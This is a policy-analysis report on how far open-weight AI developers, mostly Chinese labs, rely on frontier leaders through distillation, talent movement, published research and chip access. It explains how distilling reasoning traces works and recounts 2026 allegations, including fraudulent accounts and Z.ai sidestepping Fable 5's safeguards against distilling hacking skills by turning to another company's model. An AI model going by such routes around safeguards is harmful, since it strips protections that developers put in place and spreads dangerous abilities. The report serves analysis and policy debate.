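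In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025 to try to measure how much companies' secret methods improve performance. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Companies' own methods mattered much more among smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

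This suggests that a follower with enough chips could get most of the way to the frontier using methods everyone shares, so it would depend less on the leaders' example and more on chips. (See *Whether chip export controls stop followers from catching up*.) But Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, where a new method probably mattered most. They also had to use outside estimates of the compute used for many closed models.

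### Epoch AI's verdict on a tenfold compute gap

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways in which developers with so much less compute might keep up. Each helps close the gap only if it benefits these developers more than it benefits the leaders.

Developers of open models could invent better methods faster than the leaders, but Epoch AI thinks this route may favour the leaders, because testing ideas takes a great deal of compute and leaders can pay more for researchers. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws (which predict how models improve with size) and reasoning models. Having less compute does push developers of open models to be efficient, and a leader may hesitate to try something risky in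 a very expensive training run.

Open developers could replicate the leaders' methods. This saves some research, but leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish everything. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn what they needed by replicating others' work.

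Followers could also train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI thinks this helps them most and might narrow the compute gap severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, although a big algorithmic breakthrough could change that. This is compatible with open models being only six to eight months behind, because Epoch AI is asking whether followers can match the leaders' newest models, while the ratchet objection concerns how soon they match older ones. A follower can remain behind the leaders indefinitely and still release open models with each new capability within a year of the leaders reaching it.

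The verdict also gives some support to the ratchet objection, since the most useful of the three routes requires a leader's model to learn from. Epoch AI bases these judgements on limited evidence and hasn't tested what followers would do without the leaders.

### How long the delay would be

For steady improvements to known methods, the evidence suggests that open models would have got this far months later without the leaders, and possibly as much as two years later. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, the calculation above gives a lag of 10 months at Epoch AI's best guess and 35 months with published work alone. The real lag is six to eight months. The difference, roughly 3 to 28 months, is a crude estimate of the time followers save by learning from the leaders' models and unpublished methods. The saving could be smaller, because followers' budgets are growing and some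 have more than a tenth of a leader's compute.

Nobody knows how much later open developers would have made a breakthrough like reasoning models if a leader hadn't made it first. DeepSeek already had the algorithm and was training a strong base model, so without o1 it might have built a reasoning model a few months later than it did. But it might also have given up after the early failures, and calculations based on average progress can't rule that out. If there had never been any leaders, followers would also have lacked many of the earlier discoveries they built on, and the delay could have been many years.

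To assess the ratchet objection, we should compare leaders who race with leaders who advance more slowly, which is a less extreme comparison than having no leaders to learn from. If leaders slowed down, followers would keep everything they had already learned and lose only some of the new examples. Racing therefore probably brings a capability to open models sooner, but the time it saves them is less than they would need to reach that capability without any help.

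DeepSeek could provide better evidence by publishing the dates of its first large reinforcement learning experiments, which would show whether they began before or after o1. Leaders could also record when they make a discovery privately and how long a follower takes to publish the same thing without any hint from them. If that usually took a few months rather than years, followers would be close to independent.

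Researchers could also run a more direct test by training a model only on text from before ChatGPT's release, using published methods and a follower's budget. Comparing it with current open models would show how much of their capability came from the leaders' outputs and secrets. A full-sized version would be expensive, but Patel and Han suggest repeating their own experiment at larger scales. That would at least show whether published methods and data help large models as much as small ones.

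## How much distillation carries from leaders to followers

Followers can use the outputs of leaders' models at several stages of training. They gain most at the start of post-training, when their own model can't yet do a task at all. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which followers have to do themselves.

### What copied answers contribute

Developers use copied answers mainly in fine-tuning and mid-training, a stage of extra training on selected material after the main pretraining run. In both, the follower's model learns to predict the leader's text one fragment at a time. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a fine-tuning set usually contains around a million prompts with good answers.

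A leading model's answers are much more useful for distillation if they include the reasoning, because the follower's model can then learn how to divide up a problem, check a step and go back after a mistake, as well as what the correct answer is. Leaders therefore tend to hide the full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

Reasoning examples help because reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. If GRPO compares 16 attempts at a problem and all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each attempt. With 16 attempts at each problem, it will solve only 1.6% of them at least once. If fine-tuning on a leader's solutions raises the chance per attempt to 5%, that figure rises to 56%, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further.

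Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also distils, thinks this starting data is helpful but not essential. A developer can have its own model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the attempts that worked, and repeat. At a 0.1% success rate, each correct solution takes about 1,000 attempts, so using a leader's solutions here mostly saves compute. DeepSeek's work on R1 had already shown that a strong base model does not need a leader's solutions, although its pretraining data contained some text by OpenAI's models.

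Reinforcement learning works best on a model's own attempts, so a leader's answers are of little direct use once this stage begins. According to Millidge, the hard parts are making varied tasks that the model can't cheat on, scoring its answers reliably and keeping the training stable. Followers have to do all of this themselves. *Kimi K3*, a set of outside notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes a lot of work after fine-tuning. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train specialist versions of the model for different subjects and levels of effort, then distilled its own specialists into one model.

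A follower can also use a leader's model to grade its own model's work. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether an essay is good, so a developer may have a strong model score each attempt against written criteria and use the scores as rewards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Claude this way. Lambert doubts that it had much effect, because DeepSeek collected few samples, such scores are messy, and the best models cost too much to grade every attempt in a large training run.

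Leaders' models also help followers in ways other than distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training software and reinforcement learning tasks, and that Z.ai used Claude to write tasks and filter training data. These uses are closer to engineering work than to copying a model's answers, and the estimates below leave them out.

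### How large the measured gains are

The clearest figures come from an experiment in which DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI lists these models' scores on the AIME, MATH (another set of competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
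| Qwen2.5 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those a model uses for each fragment of text. R1 has many more in total.

The 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of R1's score on MATH but lost 22 points on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A single benchmark can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is. The experiment was also easier than copying a closed model, because DeepSeek could train on all of R1's reasoning.

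Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so distillation alone saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

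Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert writes that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The strongest model is often not the best teacher.

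Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves severalfold in compute, but less than tenfold. By the formula from the last section, a threefold saving is worth about 5 months at Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of software progress, and about 17 months at the slower rate for published work. Both figures are too high if followers who lost access could get similar data elsewhere. The 5-month figure could also be too low, because some of the fast progress behind it comes from distillation.

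Distillation saves more for a follower that wants only one narrow skill, which is a concern if that skill is hacking. Anthropic also says it found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about them, but it published no figures for this. The leader's safeguards do not carry over, so the follower would have to add its own.

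### The allegations of 2026

Anthropic has published two sets of figures. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer to it.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
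| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |

The September report also accuses SenseTime, without giving a count. In February Anthropic said the first three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It had watched MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

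The US government took up the accusations in April. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

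On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

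The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported in February that none of the first three had answered, and Alibaba did not respond when the *Global Times* asked about the charge against it in June. China's commerce ministry, however, called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, told the *Global Times* that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). A memo from Fudan University (2026) describes the dispute as an American effort to keep access to frontier AI in line with American interests.

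Large-scale distillation very probably took place. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its counts. But it gives specific figures and dates, OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints, and the replies mostly dispute the motive for the accusations.

The exchange counts don't measure how much distillation improved anyone's models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the total also includes exchanges that mainly served customers.

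Anthropic's July figures weaken one sceptical argument. In February, Lambert judged that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The July count for DeepSeek is 80 times as high and covers only two weeks.

### The steady lag, read two ways

The best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that independent invention explains this lag less well than a repeated cycle in which Chinese companies distil each new American model and release their own a few months later. Mahmood thinks the American lead might be far longer than seven months without distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the three agencies similarly call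 distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop AI.

A steady lag is weak evidence that distillation carries much capability from leaders to followers because, as in the invented model, the same lag can result whether followers mostly copy or mostly make their own progress. The lag also hasn't been very steady. On the ECI, it more than doubled between February 2025 and February 2026. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) warns about distillation but acknowledges that benchmark scores alone can't separate its effect from China's own progress.

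Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a US House committee that distillation was serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress. Chan also credited more efficient models, smuggled chips and computers rented abroad, and said that American researchers recognise some of the Chinese companies' published work as genuine innovation.

Millidge goes further and expects that losing access would do Chinese developers little harm. American companies get starting data by paying experts, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies copy models because it is much cheaper, but China has plenty of experts they could pay instead. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

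The timing of Kimi K3 supports the sceptics on one point. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* puts its launch 37 days after Claude Fable 5's, and Fable 5 was shut down for 18 of those days. That left Moonshot little time to collect answers and train on them, so Lambert thinks Kimi K3 probably gained nothing from Fable 5. Kimi K3 still beat Fable 5 on some benchmarks. However, Moonshot could have trained on answers from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says it did collect.

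Millidge and Lambert are probably right about where most of the gains in training come from, but that doesn't establish how much time distillation saves. Lambert thinks it helps most when a model enters a new field, citing CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Training on a leader's answers could add little to a follower's final score there and still let the follower start months earlier. The ratchet objection is about how soon followers reach new levels of capability, so this early help may matter more than its share of the final performance suggests.

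ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could provide a useful comparison. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower. Anthropic's lists don't include the company. If private tests showed that ByteDance's models trailed the leading models by about as much as those of companies that distil heavily, distillation would look less important. The comparison would have to allow for ByteDance having much more money and data than a start-up like Moonshot.

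### Whether leaders could cut off copying

Followers can only distil models they can use, so if leaders kept their best models from general sale, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, the frontier could advance without giving followers anything new to distil. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

Yet about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it at breaking into programs. Distillation may be the reason. According to Anthropic's September report, Z.ai tried to distil the hacking skills of Fable 5, the strongest Claude model on general sale, before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable 5's safeguards made this difficult. Z.ai then turned to another American company's top model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade answers. Only Anthropic can see the records behind this account, and it makes Anthropic's safeguards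 look good. If the account is accurate, Z.ai did not copy this ability from Mythos but may have copied much of it from the other American company's model. A company therefore achieves little by withholding or protecting a model while another sells a similar one.

Leaders can also keep selling their models and police who uses them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic said in October its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99% and the reasoning they could extract by a factor of 10 to 100. Some developers had to change their software, and the safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. These drawbacks are small, but even a 99% cut may still leave distillers enough data. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, which is more than Lambert's usual fine-tuning set. Losing the reasoning may hurt distillers more than losing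 volume.

Policing also has to stop almost every follower, because once one has learned a skill and published its weights, all the others can distil from that open model without limits. Lambert thinks open models may even be easier to learn from, because developers can modify them. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is pessimistic about policing, and Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is nearly impossible. Policing could also strain diplomatic relations. China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

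In the newsletter *Interconnected*, Kevin Xu argues that even a complete cut-off would set Chinese AI back only temporarily, and would hurt independent developers most. Large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have their own valuable data. But the three highest-scoring Chinese publishers of open weights, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are all independent. A cut-off could therefore affect open-weight models more than Chinese AI as a whole.

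The invented model gives an idea of how much a partial block would achieve. Suppose the block halved the rate at which followers copy, while the leaders kept gaining 2 points a month.

| | Case A (75% copying) | Case B (25% copying) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models after a year, no block | 16.0 points | 16.0 points |
| Open models after a year, copying halved | 10.6 points | 13.5 points |
| Open models after a year, leaders at half speed | 8.8 points | 12.5 points |
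| Eventual lag with copying halved | 8 months | 8 months |

In the first year, halving the copying rate holds open models back about three-quarters as much as halving the leaders' speed does. But once the lag has settled at eight months, open models gain 2 points a month again. A block on distillation would have to be very effective to halve the copying rate, because that rate also includes replication, which policing access does not stop.

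Withholding models works similarly. If every leader waited three months before selling each new model, and followers could copy only what was on sale, the lag in this example would eventually grow by three months. Paying customers would also wait three months, and leaders would lose revenue that pays for training. Lambert doubts that any of them would risk giving up API sales.

Even then, followers would learn something from the news that a model existed. Leaders could prevent this only by keeping quiet about what their unreleased models could do, which would leave defenders without a warning. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it told software companies to prepare, but the announcement also showed followers that such a model was possible.

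## Publications, job moves and informal talk between researchers

Even if the leaders stopped selling their best models, followers could still learn from the leaders' papers, from their former employees and from what researchers tell each other. They could also steal documents. Followers can learn a method in these ways before any model that uses it goes on sale.

### Written knowledge and know-how

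Much of AI's basic technology is public. Kaiming He and colleagues published residual learning, a way of training very deep networks, while working at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Almost all generative models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, now use the idea, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Leading developers can use published methods too, and Epoch AI notes that the big American companies still follow the academic literature.

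A paper seldom contains everything a reader needs to make a method work. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that none had succeeded using written descriptions alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Those people passed on know-how that scholars call tacit knowledge.

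Much of the know-how in AI is about what fails. Suppose a follower has 20 plausible training recipes, only one of which works. Trying them in random order takes 10.5 experiments on average. If a new employee remembers from a previous job that 15 of them fail, the average falls to 3. The employee has brought no files, so the old employer would find it hard to prove theft.

Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code. One researcher could explain a secret that short to another over dinner. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but news from inside the companies does spread, as with the rumour that Anthropic quickly replicated o1.

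Knowledge also spreads through companies that sell training data to several developers. According to unverified accounts that AI Proem collected from the Chinese industry, some followers distil a leader's model and then buy part of the data that the leader used to train it. They reportedly aim for 80–90% of the leader's capability at a fifth to a tenth of the cost. If this is true, followers can also learn from the data which skills the leader thought worth paying for.

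### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek lists the contributors to its papers, so outsiders can trace their careers. Zegart and Johnston traced them in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They updated the study in June 2026 for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
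|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 authors in the first study with experience in the United States, 31 had spent just one year there and 9 had spent five years or more. Only 3 of those 9 were still in the country. In the update, 70% of the authors who had moved between countries had ended up in China.

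These figures include some authors who did not do research, such as the 36 people who labelled data and the 7 who worked on compliance for the first paper. OpenAlex also seems to have mixed up people with the same name. It lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working at a children's hospital in Boston and at the drug company Otsuka. The study also counts Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved back and forth between the two countries, although Liang's known career was in China. Such errors probably make the authors look more international than they are.

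Zegart and Johnston call the returns to China a one-way transfer of knowledge. An opinion piece in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, similarly says that returning researchers took home "the tacit art of doing research". But few of these researchers need have spent their time in the United States at a leading AI company. The 49 authors had links to 65 American institutions, many of them universities, and no institution had links to more than three authors. Most of them probably learned general research skills, which would have been just as useful to DeepSeek if OpenAI had advanced more slowly. Their return is therefore weak evidence for the ratchet objection, which depends on followers gaining from the leaders' latest advances.

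The returnees may still matter out of proportion to their number. The 80 authors with American experience are the most cited in the updated study. Only 10 of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers have spent their whole careers in China, a smaller share than among all authors.

### Flows between China and the United States

Far more researchers have moved from China to the United States than the other way. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, were working at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

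One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. A count of people who leave can be misleading, because this one returnee started the company that now publishes the most capable Chinese open models. But Yang left Carnegie Mellon before most of the methods behind those models existed.

A larger study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025.

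| Share of NeurIPS authors studied | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Took their first degree in China and stayed to work (share of all Chinese graduates) | 57% | 69% |

China now has more of these researchers than the United States, but it educates even more than it employs. According to the study, China has a net loss of 1,729 researchers and the United States has a net gain of 2,145. About 30 Chinese researchers work in the United States for every American researcher working in China, down from 46 in 2022.

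*China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the career histories come from what researchers enter on the conference's submission site. The sample leaves out anyone who doesn't publish. Google fell from first place among employers in 2022, and Peking University took its place. Part of that change may have come from Google's staff publishing less, in which case the study overstates how many top researchers America has lost.

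The leading labs rely heavily on people educated in China. According to a count by *The Economist*, reported by 凤凰网, 15% of GPT-5's contributors have at least one degree from a Chinese university. A leaked list suggested that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence team came from China. Sheehan said in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) that no one had gained more from Chinese talent than the American AI industry.

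Money is one reason researchers work at the leading American labs. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that Chinese researchers come to the United States for better colleagues and much more compute. If he is right, chip controls help the leading labs keep their staff as well as their hardware advantage.

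### Moves from leaders to open-weight developers

The ratchet objection depends most on people who leave a leading developer with fresh knowledge and join one that publishes its weights. The clearest Chinese case is Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who joined Tencent, the owner of WeChat, in December 2025. Four months later, Tencent published the weights of Hy3 preview, its first language model under Yao (郑, *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, 2026). Yonglong Tian, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined Tencent in July. By September, Tian was in charge of Tencent's models for images and other media (TechNode, *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head*, 2026).

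Yao is credited with removing a lot of unhelpful training data and having the team care less about public leaderboards and more about what users wanted. These changes are not obviously OpenAI secrets. Tencent says the finished Hy3, released in July, beat GLM-5.1 on Tencent's own tests of office work and everyday services. But Z.ai had already replaced GLM-5.1 with a better model in June. So Yao seems to have helped Tencent catch up with other followers, but not to have raised the level of the best open model.

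Job moves between American companies are at least as important. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025 with several former colleagues, and the company now publishes one of the stronger American open models. Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers that summer and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new laboratory. Leading companies also win people back. Two of Murati's co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, presumably knowing what Thinking Machines had learned.

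Once know-how reaches one follower, it can spread quickly to others. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI team within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). A recruiter quoted in the article thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining. With so few companies, a few job changes could bring most of them up to date.

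### How fast knowledge leaks in other industries

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms about how soon rivals learned of their work. Rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Leaks within about a year are therefore normal even among firms that keep secrets, so a lag of six to eight months in AI doesn't require unusual amounts of spying.

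California courts have long refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) used monthly census surveys to compare job changes among college-educated men in the computer industry, and found that those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. California's law can't be the whole explanation, because Californians in other industries did not change employers more often than people elsewhere.

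Michigan provides a better test of the law's effect. In 1985 the state repealed its ban on non-compete clauses, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to see when inventors changed employers, and compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce the clauses. Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to move, and the fall was larger among those with specialised skills.

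People who change jobs take knowledge with them, and they mostly move locally. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) matched each patent that cited an earlier one with a similar patent from the same time that did not. The citing patents were two to six times as likely as the matched patents to come from the same metropolitan area as the earlier patent, even excluding companies' citations of their own patents. When Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) repeated the comparison with more closely matched patents, the effect within the United States largely disappeared, but inventors still cited patents from their own country more often.

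Local leaks help the leaders most, since Anthropic, OpenAI and much of Google's AI work are in the San Francisco area. California's law therefore probably does more to keep the leaders level with each other than to help Moonshot. It also helps nearby open-weight developers such as Meta and Thinking Machines, so any effect on open models should appear in American ones first.

This research is hard to convert into months of lag. Patents are a poor guide to AI, where companies prefer to keep training methods secret. Epoch AI cites a finding that when other firms working on the same technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2–3%. That is a substantial benefit, but it doesn't measure how much sooner a rival catches up.

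### Secrecy, lawsuits and prosecutions

The leaders now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 in March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. That July the newspaper reported that OpenAI allowed only selected employees to know about certain projects. Staff developing o1 had to check that a colleague was allowed to know about the model before discussing it in shared offices.

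Companies have also gone to court. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking trade secrets before a planned move to OpenAI. The best-known criminal case involves Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

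Ding's files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them in a data centre. They could help someone build a supercomputer, but they were not a recipe for a model. The trial showed that an employee could remove a great many documents before anyone noticed. It did not show that any Chinese developer made a better model because of them. (The case for espionage saving years of work rests mainly on the atomic bomb. See *The nuclear arms race as a comparison*.)

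There is no good evidence that secrecy has slowed followers. Their lag behind the frontier shrank during 2024, although OpenAI had stopped publishing details of its models the year before. The lag then grew as the leaders became more secretive, but they also bought far more compute in that period, and the frontier sped up. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing R1 within months of it. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Zegart concluded from DeepSeek's success that keeping research closed is "a failing strategy". That goes too far, because DeepSeek might have been even quicker if OpenAI had published its method.

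Waiting periods for departing staff might work better. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind employees in Britain had non-compete clauses of up to a year, with pay. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, someone who waits a year arrives at a new employer with knowledge 14 points out of date, and followers will probably have learned most of the specific recipes they know anyway. California doesn't allow such clauses, so the leaders can't use them where most of their researchers work.

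### What more secrecy would cost

Secrecy could slow this channel but not close it, and judging by the invented model, it would add little to the lag. Suppose that papers, job moves and informal talk account for a fifth of what followers copy, and that stricter secrecy stops half of it. The copying rate then falls by 10%, and a lag of 6.7 months eventually grows by about three weeks, to 7.4 months. If the share were half instead of a fifth, the same measures would add a little over two months. Nobody knows the real share. Followers would also go on publishing work that other followers could use.

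The harm that withholding research does to safety is easier to identify. Developers learn from each other's papers how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to train them to refuse harmful requests, and followers need those methods at least as much as leaders do. Leaders could publish safety research and withhold everything else, but the two overlap. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human preferences partly to make AI safer, and it later helped turn base models into popular products.

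Compartmentalizing information also means that fewer people inside a company can notice when something is going wrong. A company that puts secrecy first has a reason to keep out the independent evaluators in Amodei's pacing plan, since each of them could leak a method.

Treating Chinese researchers as suspects would be the most damaging form of secrecy. Sheehan and Zhuang recall that American prosecutors brought a series of high-profile cases against Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving, according to ICAS, a think tank that studies US-China relations. ICAS also reports that departures rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021, and that the share going to China rose from 48% to 67%. Better jobs in China explain some of that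 increase.

Restrictions on researchers would hurt the leaders more than most other ways of protecting secrets would. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that cutting educational ties risks weakening America's supply of researchers more than it harms China. The movement of researchers supports this argument. Someone the United States turns away may spend a whole career at a lab that is trying to catch up, which could help that lab more than the secrets a researcher takes when leaving OpenAI for Tencent.

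## Whether chip export controls stop followers from catching up

A researcher who leaves OpenAI knowing exactly how to train a model still needs chips to train it on. American export controls rely on this. If Chinese developers can't get enough compute, they should take longer to reach each new level of capability, while American companies can keep buying the restricted chips and aren't slowed down.

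A chip shortage slows followers by forcing them to train smaller models, test fewer ideas and move chips from research to serving customers. In the invented model, it lowers both followers' own progress and their rate of copying, since even a copied method takes compute to test and use. If controls cut both by a quarter while the leaders gain 2 points a month, the lag eventually grows from 4 months to 5.8 months in case A, where followers mostly copy, and to 9.3 months in case B, where they mostly make their own progress. Unlike a block on distillation, chip controls also slow followers who copy little.

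### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, slightly altered two of its products to fit within the limits and sold them legally as the A800 and H800. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, credits these chips with making DeepSeek's rise possible. BIS tightened the limits from 17 November 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then, sellers have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' branches abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

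Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring licences for it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The US government relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports. The Trump administration had also announced in May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration issued in its last days.

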